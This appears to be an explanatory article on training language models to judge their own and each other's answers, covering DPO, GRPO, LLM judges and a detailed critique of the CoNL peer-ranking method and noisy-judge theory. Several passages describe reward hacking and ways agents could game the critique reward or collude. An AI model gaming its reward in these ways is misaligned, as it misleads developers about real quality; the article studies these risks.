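# Training language models to judge their own and each other's solutions, starting from instruction-tuned models

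## Learning without an answer key

Self-judging is a way of training a large language model in which the model, or several copies of it, solves tasks and grades the solutions. The grades then determine how the model changes. Researchers use it mainly for tasks without an answer key, such as creative writing, open-ended dialogue and ethical reasoning. The more established methods depend either on people who rate the model's output or on ground truth, meaning the correct answer, or an outside check of it, independent of any model's opinion. Self-judging uses neither during training. It usually starts from a model that already follows instructions, and the case for it depends heavily on what that starting model can do.

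### What instruction tuning adds

A language model begins as a base model, trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions, as many web pages do. Instruction tuning is further training that makes the model respond to requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the recipe, using OpenAI's GPT-3. Forty contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the team trained the model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs. The team trained a separate "reward model" to predict those rankings, then trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the output of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the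 175-billion-parameter base model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), updated to late November 2026, still presents the stages in roughly this order.

Instruction tuning seems to improve how well models follow requests more than what they know. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) reports that a base model scored 0.681 on recalling facts, while the instruction-tuned models in the same comparison scored 0.534 to 0.613. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) also reports that base models did better in most categories of a medical benchmark and in some of its maths comparisons.

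Tuning gives the model a habit of following instructions that carries over to new kinds of request. The tuned GPT-3 could summarise code and answer questions about it, although such instructions were very rare in its training. Grading an answer is another request of this kind, and Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) treat it as one in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They give the model a question, a response and five criteria worth a point each, and ask it for a short justification and a total.

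A base model can also judge responses, with more help. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a base model a few worked examples, showed it two responses labelled A and B, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two letters. When they wanted written reasoning before the verdict, they switched to an instruction-following model because it wrote better reasoning. Tuning therefore makes it easy to obtain judgments on any criterion someone can write down, but it doesn't guarantee that those judgments are good.

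### How a reward changes a model

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a maths problem whose answer is 12. Attempt A ends in 12, B and C both end in 15, and D ends in 9. Each attempt gets a number, called a reward, and training shifts the model's probabilities so that attempts with higher rewards become more likely.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, needs only pairs: a prompt x, a preferred answer and a rejected one. "A is better than D" is such a pair. The method keeps a fixed reference copy of the model and defines an implicit reward for any answer y:

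r(x, y) = β · log [ probability of y under the current model ÷ probability of y under the reference ]

An answer therefore has a high implicit reward if the model now favours it more than the reference copy does. The constant β controls how tightly training holds the model to that copy. For each pair, training minimises

−log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the model starts out identical to the reference, both implicit rewards are zero and σ gives one half. Each update then makes A more likely relative to D. The push is strongest when the implicit rewards order the pair wrongly, and it fades as the gap opens in the right direction. The older recipe needed a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning stage, and DPO needs neither.

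Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps producing fresh attempts and learns from the rewards they earn. For each question it samples a group of answers, scores every one, and converts each reward into an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

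With an answer key, attempts A, B, C and D earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A receives an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. The update makes every token in A somewhat more likely and every token in B, C and D somewhat less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go. The original method also penalises drift from a reference model, but some later papers, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), drop that penalty. Real groups are larger than four. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, used 64 answers per question.

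If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, which is why *Reasoning Curriculum* keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. When the rewards come from a fallible judge, scoring every attempt too high by the same amount does no harm, because subtracting the group's mean removes the excess. But dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.0 exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, so a slight preference, or noise, pushes the model as hard as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

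*DeepSeekMath* also reports that this kind of training raised the accuracy of the most common answer among a model's samples, but not the chance that at least one sample was right. At least in that experiment, training seems to have made right answers more frequent where the model could already produce them occasionally. This is encouraging for self-judging because it suggests that a training signal can help just by picking out the better of the model's own attempts.

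### Tasks with a checkable answer, and the rest

For some tasks, a simple program can compute the reward. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers had the model give its final answer to each maths problem in a fixed format, then compared it with the known solution. For competitive programming, they ran the model's code against test cases. Training with these rewards, plus a minor one for formatting, raised a base model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 15.6% to 77.9%.

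No comparable program exists for grading a travel blog post. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that rules for assessing open-ended answers are extremely hard to write, and that older metrics, which count overlap with a reference text, don't work for such answers. Two excellent posts about Hawaii may share very few phrases. People can compare the posts, but they are slow and become prohibitively expensive when training needs hundreds of thousands of verdicts, so the remaining option is to use another model as the judge.

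For general requests, DeepSeek's team trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. In the final reinforcement learning stage, they used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. For the same reason, they used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks.

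A more recent practice is to give the judge a rubric, a list of explicit criteria to assess one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this as a way to extend reinforcement learning beyond domains where answers can be checked, but one that depends strongly on the quality of the judge. When *Judging the Judges* (2026) held the rubric fixed and varied the judge, the choice of judge still meaningfully affected the trained model.

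### Scores, preferences and yes-or-no verdicts

A judge can give a score, a preference between two answers, or a yes or no on correctness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists reference-guided judging, in which the judge is shown a reference answer, so this method still needs an answer key. The reference helped a great deal in a small test by Zheng and colleagues, where GPT-4 accepted wrong maths answers in 14 of 20 cases without one and 3 of 20 with one.

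Scoring takes little compute, since each answer needs only one reading. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation*, ask for a number from 1 to 10. Researchers can use the scores directly in GRPO, or pair the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in a group for DPO. But scores are coarse and unstable. Yuan and colleagues noticed that many responses received 4 out of 5, and two answers with equal scores yield no pair to learn from. They averaged the scores from three readings of each answer to reduce the noise.

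Preferences avoid the need for a consistent scale. Sui and Hooi (2026) use them in *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* because they consider relative judgments easier and more reliable than absolute ones. Their method, CoNL, has several copies of one model answer, criticise and rank each other. A preference can be used directly as a DPO pair. To get a number for each answer, one can fit the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns every answer a strength V so that a beats b with probability exp(V_a) ÷ (exp(V_a) + exp(V_b)), and picks the strengths that best explain the observed verdicts. Comparing every pair takes many judgments, since four answers make six pairs and sixteen make 120. Judges also tend to favour whichever answer they read first, so careful users ask twice with the order reversed.

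Yes-or-no judgments suit questions with a definite answer, even when that answer isn't available. Pang and colleagues ask a language model, "Is the answer to the question correct?", and convert its reply into a reward of 1 or 0. These judgments cannot distinguish between two correct answers or between two essays of different quality, but mistakes are easy to count once the correct answers are known.

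### The circularity and the proposed way out

In self-judging, a model is trained on its own judgments of which answers are correct. In the earlier example of four attempts, the flaw that led the model to answer 15 twice might also make it accept 15 and reject 12 when it grades. The rewards would then be 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages −1, +1, +1 and −1. The update would make the right answer less common and the shared wrong answer more common. The average reward would rise, so the training curves would look healthy. An answer key would reveal the problem immediately, but nothing in the training loop would.

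In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, a model compared pairs of responses using one of 16 written principles. About 183,000 of these comparisons replaced human labels for harmlessness, while the labels for helpfulness still came from humans. In 2023, Pang and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning contemplation, which removed human labels from the training loop and used the model's grades of its own answers directly as rewards. They kept the judge frozen at its starting weights while the solver (the model in its answering role) changed. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues let the judge change too. They first trained a model on human-written examples, and each new version then wrote and scored the answers used to train the next.

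CoNL belongs to this line, and Sui and Hooi take up the objection directly. They grant that their design has "an apparent circular dependency", since the agents in training evaluate one another. Their reply is that the process can bootstrap itself from a capable instruction-tuned model. The argument comes down to three premises:

1. The starting model judges better than chance. It can already spot obvious errors and make reasonable comparisons before the loop begins.
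2. Consensus tracks quality. When several judges agree that one answer is better than another, it usually is.
3. Solving and judging improve each other. Better answers make for cleaner judgments, which in turn train a better solver.

Starting with a capable model does not guarantee a link between consensus and quality without a further assumption, although Sui and Hooi write as though it does. Judges that are each right more often than not can still agree on a wrong answer if they make the same mistakes, as copies of one model easily can. The claim of mutual improvement needs separate support, because a judge that is adequate for the first batch of answers may not be adequate for the answers a later solver produces.

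Even the modest claim that models judge better than chance needs careful testing. Pang and colleagues argue that evaluating is simpler than generating, and their test asked models to write a sentence using a given set of words. In the journal version, *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) specify that the judge graded those same sentences with a yes or no. The smallest model wrote an acceptable sentence 27% of the time and judged sentences correctly 42% of the time, but always answering "no" would have been correct 73% of the time. The middle model wrote acceptable sentences 39% of the time and judged 54% correctly, while always answering "no" would have scored 61%. Only the largest model beat a fixed answer, judging 66% correctly when always answering "yes" would have scored 60%.

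## Four copies of one model that answer, criticise and rank each other

A model that gives verdicts on request may still be a poor judge, and a training loop that rewards only the solver does little to improve its judging. CoNL attempts to train the solver and the judge at once. Sui and Hooi take the idea from Wikipedia, where contributors write, others review, and reviewers show good judgment by prompting changes that the community keeps. CoNL counts a criticism as good if the answer it targets rises in the group's ranking after revision.

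They call this meta-evaluation: judging judgments to train better judges. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues had already tried a more direct version, in which the model grades its own judgments.

### The conversation

For each training problem, CoNL runs four copies of one model, called agents, with identical weights and different instructions. The conversation has four rounds:

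- Round 0: each agent writes a solution on its own.
- Round 1: each agent reads all four solutions, ranks them through statements such as "Agent 2 > Agent 0", and writes criticisms of whichever agents it chooses.
- Round 2: each agent receives the criticisms aimed at it, along with everyone's first solutions, and either revises its answer or defends it.
- Round 3: each agent reads the four revised solutions and ranks them again.

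No agent sees another's ranking, but authorship isn't hidden, because the solutions carry agent numbers and the prompt tells each agent that its own is among them. An agent may rank itself.

Each of the four copies gets different instructions, or a persona, so that they don't behave like a single model. For example, the "Rigorous Formalist" has to justify every claim, and the "Adversarial Skeptic" assumes solutions are wrong until proven otherwise. Sui and Hooi hope the personas will produce varied solutions and make collusion less likely. They report no run without personas, so it is hard to tell how much the personas help.

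Four long solutions and their criticisms can exceed the training platform's limit of 32,000 tokens. When that looks likely, a language model summarises each round's output before the next round begins. The judges may then be ranking summaries, and they would miss an error in any step that a summary leaves out.

### Turning rankings into scores

The agents' comparisons often conflict, and CoNL reconciles them with the Bradley–Terry model. The fit looks for the strengths V that maximise this product over all the observed comparisons:

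product of [ exp(V_winner) ÷ (exp(V_winner) + exp(V_loser)) ]

Suppose A beats B three times, B beats C twice, A beats C four times and C beats A once. The best-fitting strengths put A about 1.45 above B and B about 0.92 above C, which gives A roughly a 91% chance of beating C. Only the gaps have meaning, because adding 10 to all three strengths would leave every predicted probability unchanged.

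Sui and Hooi use the same example and give the scores as roughly 0.75, 0.55 and 0.30. Under their formula, those scores would give A only a 61% chance of beating C, even though A won four times out of five. They say that scores lie between 0 and 1, so they presumably rescale or constrain the fit, but they don't explain how. They would need to do so anyway, because if all four agents agree that one answer is best, its best-fitting strength is infinite.

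CoNL fits the model twice. The first rankings give each agent k an initial score, V_init(k), and the last rankings give a final score, V_final(k).

### Three rewards

Agent i can earn three rewards:

solution reward = V_final(i)

critique reward = sum, over every agent k that i criticised, of max(0, V_final(k) − V_init(k))

agreement reward = share of i's final comparisons that match the majority's

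The weights are 1, 2 and 1, with the critique reward weighted most heavily because it is supposed to teach judging. Each reward applies only to the text that plausibly earned it:

| Round | Text | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First solution | Solution reward |
| 1 | First ranking | None |
| 1 | Criticisms | Critique reward |
| 2 | Revised solution | Solution reward |
| 3 | Final ranking | Agreement reward |

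The training step then raises or lowers the probability of each stretch of text according to how its reward compares with a learned estimate of the expected reward.

Agents get no reward for the first ranking because it sets the baseline for the critique reward. Otherwise, an agent could increase its critique reward by ranking the answers it criticises too low, writing any critique, and waiting for their scores to recover. If an answer that deserved 0.43 started at 0.20 and ended at 0.71, the critic would receive 0.51 instead of 0.28. Not rewarding the first ranking removes the direct incentive to do this.

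The critique reward also can't fall below zero, so criticising one more agent never lowers the total. If three agents criticise the same solution and only one finds the error, all three receive the same amount. The first solution earns the score of the revised one, so a bad draft that others repaired does as well as a good draft. Sui and Hooi write that the agreement reward discourages both contrarianism and blind conformity, but the formula penalises only disagreement, so an agent loses reward when it correctly prefers one answer and the other three prefer another.

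### The worked examples

Sui and Hooi include three conversations to show the rewards at work. In the first, the problem asks for the largest value of x² + y² over real pairs that satisfy log₂(2x + y) = log₄(4xy). Agent 0 answers that there is no upper limit and gets an initial score of 0.43. Agent 2 objects that Agent 0 has missed a constraint. Agent 0 revises its answer to 5, and its score rises to 0.71. The critique reward is 0.71 − 0.43 = 0.28, or 0.56 after the weight of 2. (The example itself uses a weight of 5 and so arrives at 1.40, which suggests that it comes from a different configuration.)

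The second conversation is supposed to show a false criticism failing. A bug walks at random along the edges of a cube, and the problem asks for the probability that it is back at its starting corner after exactly seven moves. Agent 3 answers 91/729 and starts with a score of 0.82. Agent 1 suspects an error in Agent 3's table of transition probabilities. Agent 3 defends the table and finishes at 0.80. Agent 1 earns zero because Agent 3's score hasn't risen.

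This is how the rewards should work, but the mathematics in both examples is wrong. In the first, the equation requires 2x + y = √(4xy). Squaring both sides gives 4x² + y² = 0, so x and y must both be zero, where the logarithms are undefined. The equation therefore has no solution, and the supposedly correct answer of 5 is wrong. Agent 2 reached 4x² + y² = 0 partway through its criticism, dismissed it as a slip, and finished with 5/16. Agent 0 identified that Agent 2 had made a mistake but still settled on 5, which two agents with higher scores than Agent 0 had already given. Agent 2 seems to have earned its 0.28 because Agent 0 switched to the answer that the group already preferred.

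In the cube problem, every move changes the bug's distance from its starting corner by one, so an odd number of moves can't bring it back and the probability is zero. The transition table is also wrong. From a corner two steps away, two of the three edges lead back towards the start, but Agent 3 had only one doing so. Agent 1 was right to doubt the table, though its reasoning contained errors. It earned nothing because the group continued to support a wrong answer.

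The third conversation reaches the right final answer, 496. The problem is to count the whole numbers n below 1,000 that equal x times the whole-number part of x for some positive x. Agent 3 argues that each whole number k contributes the k values from k² up to, but not including, k(k + 1). Agent 2 wrongly objects that this counts some boundaries twice. The ranges never overlap, and the group's "corrected" method uses the same ones. Agent 2 had not found whatever was wrong with Agent 3's first answer. Agent 3's score nevertheless rose from 0.45 to 0.70, and Agent 2 earned 0.25 before weighting.

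None of the three examples shows a sound criticism being rewarded and an unsound one going unrewarded. Three examples can't establish how often this happens in training, and the benchmark results below are scored against the datasets' own answer keys, so these mistakes don't affect the scoring. But Sui and Hooi chose these examples to illustrate the method, and in two of them the group confidently settled on a wrong answer, with nothing in the training loop to correct it.

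### What a rising score measures

The third conversation also shows a problem with the scores. All four rose, from 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45 to 0.75, 0.68, 0.72 and 0.70. Only the gaps between Bradley–Terry scores carry information, so the comparisons can't explain a rise in all four. The rise must come from whatever method puts the scores between 0 and 1.

Agent 1 fell from second place to last in that conversation, but its score still rose by 0.13, so any agent that had criticised it would have earned a reward. One natural way to fix the scale is to subtract the group's average from each score. Agent 1's gain then becomes a loss of about 0.06, and Agent 3's gain shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.06.

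Fixing the scale in this way would still leave the scores relative. If a competitor makes its own answer worse, an unchanged answer's score rises and the critic of that unchanged answer is rewarded. Criticisms that improved all four answers equally would earn nothing. *Tournament Style RL*, also from ICML 2026, avoids this problem by comparing each new answer with the same fixed set of reference answers, collected and ranked before training. The score is the share of those comparisons that the answer wins. A fallible judge still decides each comparison, but a higher score at least means that the answer beat more of the same reference answers.

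Criticism may not be the cause of an improvement in Round 2, because an agent also sees its peers' first solutions. It can fix a wrong answer by copying a better one, and everyone who criticised the wrong answer still earns the reward. A run in which agents revise after reading only the solutions would separate the two effects, but Sui and Hooi don't report one.

Other work gives mixed support for training critics on how well their criticism improves answers. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that trained critics substantially raised the pass rates of code-writing models, including models stronger than the one they were trained with. Code is a convenient case because tests give a clear pass or fail. *Critique-RL* (2026) reports that rewarding critics solely for the quality of the revised answers often produces unsatisfactory critics, even though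 their feedback becomes more helpful. Giving useful advice and recognising a right answer may be partly separate skills, and CoNL depends on both.

### Results from strong and weak starting models

Sui and Hooi trained four small open models: Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B from Alibaba, and Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B from Meta. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. They tested the models on six sets of problems. Three cover mathematics (DeepMath and the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME), two cover hard science questions (GPQA Diamond and FrontierScience), and one covers competitive programming (USACO).

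The main baselines were two forms of majority-answer training, which rewards a solution for matching the majority answer and can fail when the majority is wrong. One samples four separate solutions. The other uses CoNL's four-round conversation but rewards only agreement with the majority of the revised answers. The comparison also included methods without training, such as a debate in which four agents revise their answers over three rounds.

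Averaging each model's accuracy over the six test sets gives:

| Starting model | Untrained, one answer | Untrained, debate | Majority-answer training, four rounds | CoNL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 51.8% | 54.3% | 60.4% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.9% | 44.8% | 49.1% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | 17.4% | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.4% | 16.1% | 19.8% | 22.3% |

CoNL scores about 13, 10, 9 and 8 points higher than a single answer from the untrained model, in the order of the table. The strongest starting model gained the most points, but the weak ones gained more relative to their starting scores. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B rose from 60.0% to 76.5% and Llama-3.2-3B from 11.5% to 19.8%. CoNL's margin over majority-answer training is smaller, at about 5 points for Qwen3-8B and between 2 and 3 for the others.

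CoNL doesn't always beat majority-answer training. On DeepMath, Qwen3-4B reached 84.9% with CoNL and 85.2% with majority-answer training. On USACO, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.0% with CoNL and 7.2% with majority-answer training. The preprint's text gives the CoNL score for Llama-3.1-8B on USACO as 8.0%, but in the results table that figure belongs to Llama-3.2-3B.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from training. CoNL's accuracy is measured on the top-ranked of four answers, after a round of criticism and revision, while the untrained figure in the first column is for a single attempt. Sui and Hooi don't include the obvious control, which is to run the same four rounds with the untrained model and take its top-ranked answer. The untrained debate comes closest, and it gained only 2 to 3 points. That suggests training does matter, although the debate doesn't rank the answers and choose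 one, as CoNL does. The comparison with majority-answer training has a similar flaw, since those models submit the majority answer while CoNL submits the top-ranked one.

The models also trained on problems from the benchmarks used to test them, though without the answers, which Sui and Hooi call test-time training. This is legitimate for a method that needs no labels, since someone with a batch of unsolved problems could do the same. But the results don't show how well the models handle problems they haven't trained on. Some of the tests are also very small. Each AIME exam has 30 problems, so CoNL's 6.7-point lead over four-round majority-answer training on AIME 2024 amounts to two problems, averaged over three runs.

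Sui and Hooi also write that CoNL closely matches reinforcement learning with ground truth. Their evidence is a set of training curves on DeepMath alone, and their main results table has no ground-truth run. In the curves, CoNL's accuracy climbs steadily while majority-answer training becomes erratic. The horizontal axis ends at 100 steps but the caption mentions 10,000, so it is unclear how long training stayed stable.

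Every test in the January preprint has a checkable answer, although the method is meant for tasks that lack one. This makes errors countable, but it may also make judging easier, since four agents can point to an arithmetic slip and agree on it but may not agree that a paragraph is dull. In the summary of the ICML version, Sui and Hooi report that they also tested CoNL on creative writing, health advice and research planning, and that it clearly beats other label-free methods and comes close to training with ground-truth labels. This partly answers the objection, but the creative writing results can be no more reliable than whoever or whatever graded them.

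### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts of CoNL matter, Sui and Hooi retrained Qwen3-8B, leaving out a different part of the method each time. They measured accuracy and Rank-ρ, the correlation between the group's ranking of its final answers and their correctness. Zero means the ranking carries no information about correctness, and a negative value means the group tends to rank wrong answers above right ones.

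| Version | DeepMath accuracy | DeepMath Rank-ρ | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 Rank-ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CoNL | 87.1% | 0.78 | 73.5% | 0.65 |
| No critique reward | 83.5% | 0.55 | 68.2% | 0.44 |
| No agreement reward | 85.2% | 0.68 | 70.5% | 0.56 |
| No solution reward | 84.8% | 0.70 | 69.8% | 0.58 |
| No blind ranking | 82.5% | 0.45 | 67.5% | 0.39 |

The critique reward matters more than the other two rewards, for both solving and ranking. But removing blind ranking lowers accuracy more than removing the critique reward does, by 4.6 points against 3.6 on DeepMath and 6.0 against 5.3 on AIME 2025. Sui and Hooi's figures therefore contradict their claim that the critique reward has the strongest effect on accuracy of any component.

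It isn't clear what "no blind ranking" changed. In the main text, Sui and Hooi discuss it as a test of hiding the rankings. In an appendix, they attribute the same fall from 0.78 to 0.45 to removing the initial ranking baseline, and cite it as evidence for giving the first ranking no reward. Those are three different changes, so the largest effect in the study shows that the handling of the first ranking matters, but not which change caused the fall.

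The version that rewarded only the criticisms and final rankings, not the text of any solution, is perhaps the most informative. It still reached 84.8% on DeepMath, compared with 70.5% for a single answer from the untrained model and 78.8% for four-round majority-answer training. One explanation is that learning to judge also improves solving, as the third premise requires. Another is that a good part of the advantage comes from drafting, revising and choosing among four answers, which an untrained model can also do. The missing control would help to decide between these explanations.

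Removing one reward at a time gives some better evidence that solving problems and ranking solutions help each other. Without the agreement reward, which applies only to rankings, the share of DeepMath problems with a right answer among the top-ranked solutions fell from 89.5% to 87.8%. Without the solution reward, ranking quality fell from 0.78 to 0.70. Both effects are modest but in the predicted direction.

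The Rank-ρ values are hard to interpret. Sui and Hooi describe 1 as a perfect score, but a ranking of four answers without ties can't reach 1 when each answer is either right or wrong. The maximum is 0.77 if one or three of the answers are right, and 0.89 if two are. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the correlation is undefined. An average of 0.78 would therefore mean almost flawless ranking wherever ranking was possible, unless the calculation handles the undefined cases specially. The differences between versions are probably more reliable than the absolute values.

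Adding agents helped up to a point. DeepMath accuracy rose from 84.5% with two agents to 87.1% with four, but only to 87.4% with eight. On AIME 2025, eight agents did slightly worse than four. Copies of one model may often fail on the same problems, in which case extra copies add little.

Sui and Hooi also found that, on DeepMath, the critique process corrected 82.4% of the solutions that were initially wrong and made 3.1% of the initially correct ones wrong. On AIME 2025, the rates were 41.2% and 9.4%. These results are encouraging because swapping answers at random would make far more correct solutions wrong.

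However, the DeepMath rates don't fit well with the other results. If 70.5% of first solutions were right, as for the untrained model, these rates would mean that about 93% of revised solutions were right. Yet Sui and Hooi report that at least one of the four agents was right on only 89.2% of the problems, and the average agent can't do better than that. The rates probably cover only a subset of solutions, such as those that received a criticism. They also describe the model after training, so they don't show whether its criticisms were any good when the loop began.

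### The bootstrapping argument

The method above depends on the group tending to prefer better solutions from the start. In an appendix, Sui and Hooi argue that starting from capable instruction-tuned models "ensures" a positive correlation between peer consensus and solution quality. Real flaws then tend to attract criticism that leads to a fix and a higher score. When a criticism is false, the agent that receives it defends itself, its score stays level, and the critic earns nothing.

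Sui and Hooi never measure the correlation at the start of this chain. Rank-ρ measures it, but they report it only for trained versions of Qwen3-8B, and not at all for the other three models. They already had the answer keys for evaluation, so running the four rounds once before training would have given them the correlation, along with the missing control for the accuracy results.

Their evidence instead is that training was stable and looked like training with ground truth. This is some support, since Qwen3-8B probably would not have reached 87.1% on DeepMath if the group had usually preferred wrong answers. But the starting model was already right on 70.5% of those problems, so they are a fairly easy test of consensus.

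The Llama models are a harder test because they began no better than chance on GPQA, scoring 23.0% and 22.0% when guessing among the four options would score 25%. CoNL raised their scores to 34.0% and 30.5%. It isn't obvious how models whose answers are no better than guesses could reach a useful consensus. Part of the low start may reflect answers in the wrong format, which training can fix without improving judgment. The models may also have learned mostly from easier problems. DeepMath supplied 3,500 of the training problems and the other benchmarks only a few hundred, and Llama-3.1-8B already scored 45.0% on DeepMath. Sui and Hooi suggest a similar "natural curriculum", in which problems that at least one agent can solve teach the judging skills needed for harder ones.

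The argument also depends on the agents making different mistakes. Sui and Hooi say that they tend to. For example, one agent may slip in its algebra while another misreads a constraint. As evidence, they report that on DeepMath at least one of the four answers was right on 89.2% of the problems, and the top-ranked answer was right on 87.1%. That gap shows only that the group ranked a wrong answer above an available right one on about 2% of the problems. It is little evidence of whether the agents' errors differed, and in two of the three published conversations several agents accepted the same wrong result.

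Self-Refine, one of the untrained methods in the comparison, offers a little indirect evidence about the starting judges. In it, a model criticises and rewrites its own answer three times. Averaged over the six test sets, this raised accuracy by 2.4 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.2 points for Llama-3.2-3B, with the other two models in between. Before any training, then, the models' feedback on their own work seems to have done slightly more good than harm. That fits the first premise, but it concerns one model revising its own answer, whereas CoNL needs four copies to rank each other's answers correctly more often than not. The smallest model may also not have been instruction-tuned. Sui and Hooi list it as Llama-3.2-3B, Meta's name for a base model, while the names of the other three include "Instruct". All four models improved, so the experiments can't show how weak a starting judge can be before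 the loop fails.

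## What theory requires of the starting judge

If a judge's mistakes are random, there is an exact answer to how weak it can be before training does harm. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive it for GRPO with a judge that gives each answer a yes or a no. The answer depends on Youden's J, a measure from 1950 that compares two acceptance rates:

J = share of right answers the judge accepts − share of wrong answers it accepts

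A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that flips a coin or accepts everything has a J of 0. J is negative if the judge accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

### From verdicts to learning

Take one question, and let p be the probability that the solver gets it wrong. On average, a GRPO update changes p in three steps:

1. Verdicts become advantages. Right answers earn J more reward than wrong ones on average. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ(p), so the average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ(p).
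2. Advantages move the log-odds of a wrong answer, log(p/(1 − p)). The solver gives a wrong answer with probability p, which moves the log-odds by (1 − p) times that answer's advantage. It gives a right answer with probability 1 − p, which moves them by −p times the advantage. The two add up to −p(1 − p) · J/σ(p).
3. The log-odds move p. A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

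With η for the learning rate, the result is

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²

J is the only factor that can be negative, so its sign determines the direction of change. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer and eventually die out. If J is zero, p only drifts at random. If J is negative, right answers die out, which Rad and colleagues call anti-learning. Change is slow when the solver is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. A solver that never gets a question right doesn't improve on it, because training has no right answer to make more likely.

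### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Suppose a solver is right 40% of the time, and its judge accepts 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are correct 58% of the time, which is worse than rejecting everything (60%). But J, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, is 0.2, so training helps. Right answers get an average advantage of about +0.24 and wrong ones about −0.16.

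Now suppose a solver is right 90% of the time, and its judge accepts 95% of right answers and 97% of wrong ones. This judge is correct 86% of the time, mostly because few of the answers are wrong. J is −0.02, so training makes the solver worse. The solver's accuracy at first falls about 30 times more slowly than it rose in the first example, then falls faster as wrong answers become more common.

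The smallest model that Pang and colleagues tested was less accurate than always answering "no", but its J would still have been positive if it accepted more than about two-thirds of the good sentences. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether J was positive, so studies of judges need to report the two acceptance rates separately.

### Rate and fate

Rad and colleagues conclude that noise in the judge changes how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, provided that J stays positive. Their equation implies that the delay grows as the model improves, so a judge with a J of 0.5 can require more than the roughly twofold increase in steps they suggest. With a judge that accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, which gives that J, going from 50% wrong to 10% takes about 2.4 times as long as with a perfect judge, and going from 50% to 1% takes about five times as long.

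The conclusion also assumes that training omits GRPO's optional penalty for drifting from a reference model. With the penalty, the share of wrong answers settles above zero at a level that depends on J, so a noisier judge leads to a worse final solver no matter how long training runs.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped verdicts at random to produce a chosen J. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

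| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change fits the theory in every row, but the speed doesn't. A J of −0.1 should produce the slowest change of any non-zero setting, yet the model lost nearly all of its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing solver writes longer answers, which overrun the length limit and get no reward even when they are right, so J would have fallen further during training. The runs also stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy ones were still behind, so they don't show that noisy and clean training end in the same place.

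The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones. Early training explains this better than the late-training formulas to which Rad and colleagues relate it, which imply the opposite. When most answers are wrong, a judge that never accepts a wrong one gives out few rewards, so σ(p) is small and each reward counts for more. By the equation, training at the starting accuracy is about 2.3 times as fast with this judge as with the other. Self-judging on hard problems also starts with mostly wrong answers.

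### How much random noise training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied the noise more finely. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, and used the true tests to score it on 90 others. The score, roughly the share of tests passed, started at 0.487 and peaked at 0.900 with clean rewards.

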